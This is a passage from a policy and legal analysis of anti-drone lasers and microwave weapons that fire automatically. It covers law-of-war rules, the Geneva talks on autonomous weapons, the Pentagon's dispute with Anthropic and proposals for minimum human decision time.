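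Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose a microwave beam aimed at a drone would also shut down equipment in a clinic. Stopping a drone about to hit a full barracks might justify some risk to the clinic, but stopping one only taking photographs almost certainly would not. Software could estimate how much of the beam would reach the clinic, but people have to judge how much harm the military gain can justify. A commander could make that judgement beforehand by forbidding automatic fire toward the clinic.

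The argument about machine speed bears on the legal duty to take precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must cancel the attack if they learn that the target is not military. What is feasible depends partly on time, but short warning doesn't excuse a lack of preparation. If a register of friendly drones or a better radar position was available, a commander who ignored it would have trouble claiming that verification was impossible.

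With automatic fire, the duty to take precautions falls mainly on the people who set the limits and switch the mode on, perhaps hours before a target appears. They have to expect that the surroundings will stay much the same, or that someone will switch the mode off if the surroundings change. That expectation is easier to justify for one watch on the open sea than for a month beside an airport.

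These rules apply in armed conflict. Outside it, domestic law and aviation rules determine whether a crew may shoot at a drone, and the threshold for using force is generally higher.

### Legal review and the ban on blinding lasers

Article 36 of the same treaty requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The US directive requires a similar review and extends it to modifications. Adding automatic fire to an existing laser should therefore require a new legal review, even when the weapon is exempt from senior review. The lawyers would need to know what the software can mistake for a target and how often, which they can't determine from the laser's power and wavelength.

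Lasers also have their own treaty, the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which states adopted in 1995 and the United States joined in 2009. It bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind people looking with the naked eye or through ordinary glasses, even if blinding is only one of the weapons' combat functions. It also bars states from transferring such weapons to anyone.

An anti-drone laser doesn't break this ban merely because its beam could blind someone. The protocol excludes blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, including the use of lasers against optical equipment, so a ship may dazzle a drone's camera. A weapon designed to seek out and permanently blind enemy soldiers would be illegal, even if it were also useful against drones.

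The protocol defines blindness narrowly. The loss of sight must be irreversible and seriously disabling, which means vision worse than 20/200 using both eyes. Losing the sight of one eye may not meet this definition, and temporary dazzling certainly does not.

Even when blinding would be incidental, users of any military laser must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid permanently blinding people, including training and other practical measures. Clearing the beam path is an obvious measure, since the 50-kilowatt laser in the earlier example could endanger eyes for hundreds of kilometres. Blinding an airline pilot also counts as civilian harm under the proportionality rule, and could cause far more harm if the aircraft crashed. The protocol doesn't address whether a person or a machine fires the laser, so an automatic weapon must meet the same standard. No comparable treaty deals specifically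 with microwave weapons.

### The Geneva decision

The blinding protocol belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states are also discussing autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, the convention's members agreed to develop rules within two years but left open whether to make them legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). All three have developed laser weapons.

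The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook but did not succeed. The members agreed to more talks instead. Supporters of a treaty complained of another two-year delay, while the meeting's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The decision creates no new limits on weapons, so it doesn't change what a laser crew may do now.

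The talks will build on three years of work by a group of government experts, which adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Its chair told a preparatory meeting that the group's task was to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", according to a UN transcript. A working draft from 2025 described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. This description does not distinguish between people and objects as targets. Read literally, it would include a defensive laser that fires at drones by itself, although governments could argue that the word "lethal" excludes such a weapon.

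Being included would not make such a laser illegal. The 2025 draft also proposed limits on target types, area and duration, and many defensive weapons could operate within those limits. States still have to agree on the final wording, and those with automatic ship defences have a strong reason to protect these systems.

### The Red Cross's proposed limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has proposed stricter rules since 2021. These would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. They would allow other autonomous weapons but limit what they target, where, how long and how widely they operate, and the situations in which armed forces use them. People would also have to supervise these weapons and be able to step in and switch them off in time.

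A supervised laser defending a warship against missiles on the open sea could probably meet these conditions, but probably not if it fired automatically beside a busy airport, because the Red Cross suggests restricting such weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects.

Commercial drones would be the hardest case. The Red Cross gives objects that are military "by nature" as an example of acceptable targets. An anti-ship missile fits that description, but a shop-bought quadcopter becomes a military target only through its use. If states strictly limited autonomous fire to objects that are military by nature, a laser could fire by itself at the missile, but a person would have to decide whether to fire at the quadcopter, even in a swarm. In the earlier raid, that requirement would let four more drones through, or none if the base detected the swarm early enough.

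## The arguments over letting these weapons fire on their own

In March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, asked on a podcast who could oppose a laser that takes down drones by itself while soldiers on a base sleep. He was describing his dispute with the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons, according to SecurityWeek. His example is probably the strongest case for letting a directed-energy weapon fire without a person's approval.

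### Sleeping soldiers

The laser targets machines, so nobody dies if it works as intended. It protects people who can't protect themselves and who may die without it. Earlier in the same episode of All-In, *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), a host mentioned a drone strike on a base in Kuwait that had killed six US Army reservists that week.

The best-known moral objection to autonomous weapons is that they attack people, so it hardly applies to this laser, which burns uncrewed drones. Human Rights Watch notes that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called weapons that attack people by themselves "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable". Automatic guns have long done work similar to the laser's. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the current US directive on autonomous weapons, told Schneider that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous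 weapons since the early 1980s.

Michael gave a fuller version to Pirate Wires, in which hundreds of drones descend on the base at night and no human can defend against them. He is right that nobody could approve so many shots one by one. At 10 seconds each, approving shots at 200 drones would take 33 minutes. But one laser like the one in the earlier drone raid could stop only 11 of them, whether or not a human approved each shot, so the base would need 19 lasers or, more sensibly, a microwave weapon.

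Bases normally keep someone on watch while the other soldiers sleep. If that person knows how to use the weapon, they can authorize fire on the whole swarm with one decision. The example therefore best supports autonomous fire at a small outpost where no trained operator is awake, or against drones that appear too late for even one human decision.

### What Anthropic objected to

Anthropic doesn't seem to have opposed the laser. Michael himself said that when he described the night attack, Anthropic's team granted an exception for it. The two sides disagreed about who should decide on such exceptions and how far to trust the company's AI model, Claude.

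According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all its restrictions except those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts its use in defence work.

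The day before, Anthropic's chief executive had written in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make these systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

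When reporters asked about Michael's podcast comments, Anthropic pointed to another part of that statement, which says that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. Amodei (2026) also wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

The most heated disagreement is over what Amodei said when Michael raised a missile attack like the one in his 90-second scenario. Michael says Amodei told him to call if he needed another exception, and that 20 people in the room could confirm this. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Anthropic called a similar account "patently false". Its spokesman said every draft contract would have allowed "missile defense and similar uses". In both accounts, Anthropic was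 willing to allow missile defence.

It is less clear whether Anthropic's restriction, without an exception, would have covered a laser that burns drones. A ban on "lethal" autonomous warfare might not cover it, because the drones carry no people. But Amodei's statement defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop and automate selecting and engaging targets. That definition would include an unsupervised laser.

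Michael's better argument is that a list of exceptions can't cover everything. He said he couldn't predict all the ways the military might use AI over the next 20 years. That is a reasonable complaint about a supplier's contract. The Pentagon's own directive also combines general rules with a list of exemptions, but the Pentagon can change it without a company's consent.

A base-defence laser probably doesn't need Claude, since Phalanx, the automatic ship gun, works with radar and fixed rules. Horowitz agreed with Anthropic that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, aren't ready for autonomous weapons, but he said the Pentagon wasn't asking for such weapons and called the dispute needless. In April, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) found no public evidence that the Pentagon was using any leading AI model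 inside an autonomous weapon.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote in February that the department didn't want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fortune (2026). A week later, Michael defended a laser that fires when everyone is asleep. These Pentagon statements are hard to reconcile unless switching the laser on counts as human involvement.

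The courts have so far split. In August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate risk designation 2–1, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In October, 17 former officials asked that court to reconsider, as Vincent (2026) reported for DefenseScoop. These cases concern the government's power over a supplier, so they don't settle when a laser may fire by itself.

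### When the object isn't a hostile drone

In his example, Michael assumes that everything the laser shoots at is a hostile drone. He told All-In that with a laser "you'd be pretty okay making mistakes", because a mistake means missing the drone. But a laser can hit the wrong object, and the two mistaken shootings in Texas had happened in the month before he spoke.

An object that looks the size of a drone on a screen may be a crewed aircraft. A ten-metre helicopter 5 kilometres away appears the same size on camera as a one-metre drone 500 metres away. Radar can measure the distance, and the software can be programmed not to fire at anything large or anything that broadcasts a friendly signal. These checks would protect most helicopters, though perhaps not a military one flying with its transponder off towards a base whose radar has failed.

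The object may also be a civilian's drone. A commander whose base is under attack could reasonably accept destroying a hobbyist's quadcopter to protect a barracks. On an ordinary night at a base in the United States, the same shot would destroy someone's property for little benefit, and the wreckage might land on a road.

Michael accepted part of this objection. He said the military would take less risk in densely populated areas and that no system posing a real risk to civilians was ready for use. By that standard, his laser might suit a remote base in a war zone but not one beside an airport.

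His other reply was that people make mistakes too. He mentioned Kuwaiti forces hitting an American aircraft because they had failed to identify it, and compared autonomous weapons to self-driving cars, which look frightening but could save lives. Horowitz made a similar argument. He said that a weapon that hits the right target more often than a tired 18-year-old does seems like a better weapon, provided that people remain responsible for it. The argument is sound, but applying it requires error rates for both the software and human operators in the same conditions, and no armed force appears to have published these for lasers.

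A change in the US directive could also affect which mistakes count as unintended engagements. According to Human Rights Watch, the 2012 version defined these as force that damages people or objects the operator didn't mean to target, while the 2023 version refers to force used "against" them. Human Rights Watch worries that the new wording leaves out unintended harm from an attack on the right target. For example, if a laser hit the correct drone and then injured a pilot flying behind it, the definition might not cover the injury. A Pentagon official told the group that the change was meant to broaden the definition.

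### How a defensive exemption could spread

Human Rights Watch doesn't entirely reject Michael's example. In its review of the 2023 directive, it wrote that the exemption for defence against time-critical or saturation attacks "may be legitimate". (It described the exempt weapons as semi-autonomous, but the exemption is for autonomous weapons that an operator supervises.) It mainly objects that the directive still lets the Pentagon develop autonomous weapons that target people if senior officials approve, and that a waiver can remove even that review. It and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic want a ban on weapons of that kind and on any others that choose and attack targets without "meaningful human control".

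The worry about exemptions is that a weapon approved for one purpose will end up serving another. A truck-mounted laser that guards a base can also travel with an advancing column and shoot down the defenders' drones. It would still be protecting the vehicles around it, so it might stay within the exemption while helping an attack. Engineers could later add small boats or unoccupied trucks to its list of targets.

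These weapons can also pass to users outside the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch warned in 2023 that the directive binds only that department and that the United States had no equivalent policy for border control or law enforcement. Three years later, the border agency fired a laser near El Paso that it had borrowed from the Pentagon. A person presumably authorised that shot, but the episode shows that a military laser can reach an agency with different rules. Exports raise the same problem, because the buyer decides how to use the weapon.

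Phalanx is the best evidence against this worry. It has had an automatic mode for decades and is still mainly a last defence against missiles. But it is a short-range gun, usually bolted to a ship, while a laser can be mounted on a truck, and an update can change its target list. The directive requires another review when a weapon's software, targets or surroundings change substantially, but that helps only if someone recognises the change and the new use isn't also exempt.

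The Congressional Research Service lists two laws that help keep Congress informed. One requires the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days, and the other requires annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. If the Pentagon decided that an anti-drone laser wasn't lethal, it might leave the laser out of the annual reports. Congress could close that gap by asking the Pentagon to report every weapon with an automatic mode, whatever its target.

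### Decoys

An enemy can send decoys to take advantage of automatic fire. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require more human control, argues that an enemy who can predict an autonomous weapon's behaviour can exploit it. The group adds that trained software, unlike the fixed rules in older air defences, can produce wrong results with high confidence when it encounters things that weren't in its training examples.

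Suppose 11 armed drones and 11 harmless decoys approach the base in the drone raid. A laser that can't tell them apart has time for 11 shots and stops five or six armed drones on average. An operator who can always tell them apart, but needs 10 seconds for each object, stops only three or four because half the checks are spent on decoys. The laser therefore stops more armed drones by firing without identifying its targets, unless heat limits it to eight shots, in which case it stops four on average.

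Harmless decoys are therefore a weak argument for human approval. Michael suggested using AI to separate real drones from decoys, and if that worked, it would help a human operator as well as an automatic weapon. The argument is stronger if the enemy wants the laser to hit something valuable, such as a neutral country's aircraft. An officer who knows that a diplomatic flight is due may suspect a mistake that the software fails to detect.

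### Escalation before anyone wakes up

In the drone raid, an automatic laser could shoot down 11 drones in 77 seconds. If the drones belonged to a neighbouring country and had strayed across the border, its government might learn of the shooting before the base commander did. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists accidental escalation among the dangers of autonomous weapons. The danger grows if the neighbour's weapons also respond automatically, as in the earlier example of satellites and lasers.

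A laser with a range of 5 kilometres is less likely than most weapons to start this kind of exchange. It can't strike the other country's cities or airfields, and shooting down a drone kills nobody. Not firing can also escalate a crisis, since a government whose soldiers have been killed in their sleep will be under pressure to retaliate.

Horowitz told Schneider that things are more likely to go badly wrong if poorly informed senior leaders trust AI advice too much than if a weapon at the front does something unintended. That seems right for the largest risks, but the two problems could combine. A president might be told that a base has just destroyed 11 attacking drones without learning that software alone had classified them as attacking.

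Commanders could limit the danger by setting the laser to wake the duty officer as soon as it detects drones and to stop firing after a fixed number of shots unless someone renews permission. If the radar detects the drones at 10 kilometres, the officer has 100 seconds before the first shot. The shot limit would be risky in a large attack if nobody answered, so it suits a tense border in peacetime better than a war.

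### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose an autonomous laser destroys a police helicopter. Everyone involved could plausibly blame someone else. The commander switched the laser on, an engineer chose what its software could recognise, an official approved the tests, and the police may not have announced the flight.

Horowitz answers that US policy and the law of war require a person to be responsible for any use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous system. He says a trained commander has to decide to activate the weapon and is accountable if something goes wrong. Armed forces also have a strong reason to want reliable weapons, because their members' lives depend on them.

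Schneider asked how much those rules were worth if leaders ignored them. Horowitz replied that anyone with that fear had grounds to refuse every Pentagon contract, and that the problem wasn't specific to autonomous weapons. He is right that a lawless commander can misuse any weapon, but an automatic weapon also removes an operator who might refuse an unlawful order or notice a mistake.

Someone can also be responsible in principle without facing any consequences. The American investigation of the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado, for example, found no negligence. That may have been fair to the crew, but it left nobody to answer for two deaths. A signed order stating who switched on the automatic mode, within what limits and until when would make responsibility clearer. It would take little effort and wouldn't slow the laser down.

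Commanders also have more incentive to stop hostile drones than to spare a stranger's, because a missed drone may kill their own soldiers, while burning a stranger's drone probably leads only to some paperwork. Reliable weapons benefit both the soldiers and the strangers, but when reducing the risk to one group increases the risk to the other, a commander will naturally favour the soldiers.

### A five-second minimum

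In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a law giving people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress. The rule would not cover "time-critical defensive systems" for which no delay is acceptable.

The group argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that they gain little after about seven. It cites a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and Canadian defence research on telling friend from foe. Checking the road is a different task from identifying a distant drone, so these numbers are only a rough guide. By the proposal's own account, an operator can't properly assess and override a recommendation when an engagement lasts 10 seconds or less, which would make a five-second window too short.

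A five-second wait for human approval would rarely make a base-defence laser much less effective. In the drone raid, the laser stops 11 drones if the wait ends before they come within range, 10 if each later wait overlaps with the previous shot, and 6 if the laser sits idle during every wait. A competent designer would avoid the last arrangement, so the wait would let through at most one more drone.

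There could be just enough time for the wait even with the fast missile that a ship first detects at 10 kilometres. The missile takes 5.6 seconds to come within the laser's range. If the software needed one second to recognise it and the crew then had five to decide, the laser's five-second dwell would end with the missile 100 metres from the ship. The group was sensible to exclude such cases, which leaves fairly little of this class of weapon for the rule to cover.

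| Use | Would the rule apply? | Likely cost of waiting five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Laser against one slow drone detected at 10 km | Unclear, since the shot may not count as lethal | None |
| Laser or microwave weapon against a drone swarm | Probably not | Usually one drone or none |
| Shipboard laser against a fast missile detected late | No | Possibly the ship |
| Jammer that blinds a missile's seeker | No | Possibly the aircraft |
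| Laser attacking crewed aircraft or occupied vehicles | Yes, unless a commander waives it | Depends on the target |

Critics fear an exemption could spread to offensive uses, and the rule would matter most for those. It could also help with slow drones if Congress defined "time-critical" by the number of seconds available instead of leaving the definition to the military.

The group's evidence fits its proposal poorly. The group relies heavily on the Patriot shootdowns, but the proposal would probably exclude Patriot because it defends against fast missiles. The group also says the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than 10 seconds, but the British inquiry found that they had about a minute. If the inquiry is right, the crew had roughly 12 times the proposed minimum and still made the mistake. The group concedes that time isn't enough without training, clear displays and commanders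 who encourage doubt.

The proposal's best feature is that it puts the burden of proof on those who want automatic fire. A commander would have to explain why five seconds was too long, and Congress would learn how often that happened. But the proposal leaves unclear whether the weapon may fire if nobody answers within five seconds. If it may, the rule guarantees only a brief chance to veto the shot, but if it must wait for approval, a sleeping operator would leave the base undefended.

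### Buying more time

The time available to decide whether to fire depends partly on choices governments make long before an attack. Over flat ground, a radar on a 10-metre mast has a line of sight to a drone at an altitude of 30 metres from about 30 kilometres away. If the drone is detected only 3 kilometres from the base, the cause is more likely to be hills, buildings, a weak radar or a drone that reflects little than the drone's speed. A second sensor placed 5 kilometres further out would add 100 seconds of warning against drones flying at 50 metres a second.

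Adding weapons can also relieve the pressure on operators. A second laser with its own operator doubles the number of targets that people can approve, and interceptor drones further out can thin the swarm before it arrives. Each operator then doesn't have to fire at every doubtful object, because the base has other defences.

The obvious reply is that all this costs money. An outpost set up last week may have one laser and no distant sensors. Even if someone should have bought a better radar, the commander has to defend the outpost tonight with what is there.

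Extra distance also adds less time against faster targets. Those 5 kilometres add 33 seconds against a jet-powered drone flying at 150 metres a second, and less than 6 against a missile flying at 900. A government that says it lacks time for a human decision against slow drones has often failed to place its sensors far enough out. For the fastest missiles, it might have to place them tens of kilometres out, perhaps in another country's territory, to give a person enough time to decide.

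A commander may be right to switch on automatic fire in an emergency even if officials were wrong not to equip the base with radar that detects drones earlier. But a working automatic mode could remove the pressure to buy that radar, making the emergency measure permanent. To prevent this, permission to fire automatically at slow drones could expire after a few months unless the commander showed what earlier detection would cost and why the base still lacked it.
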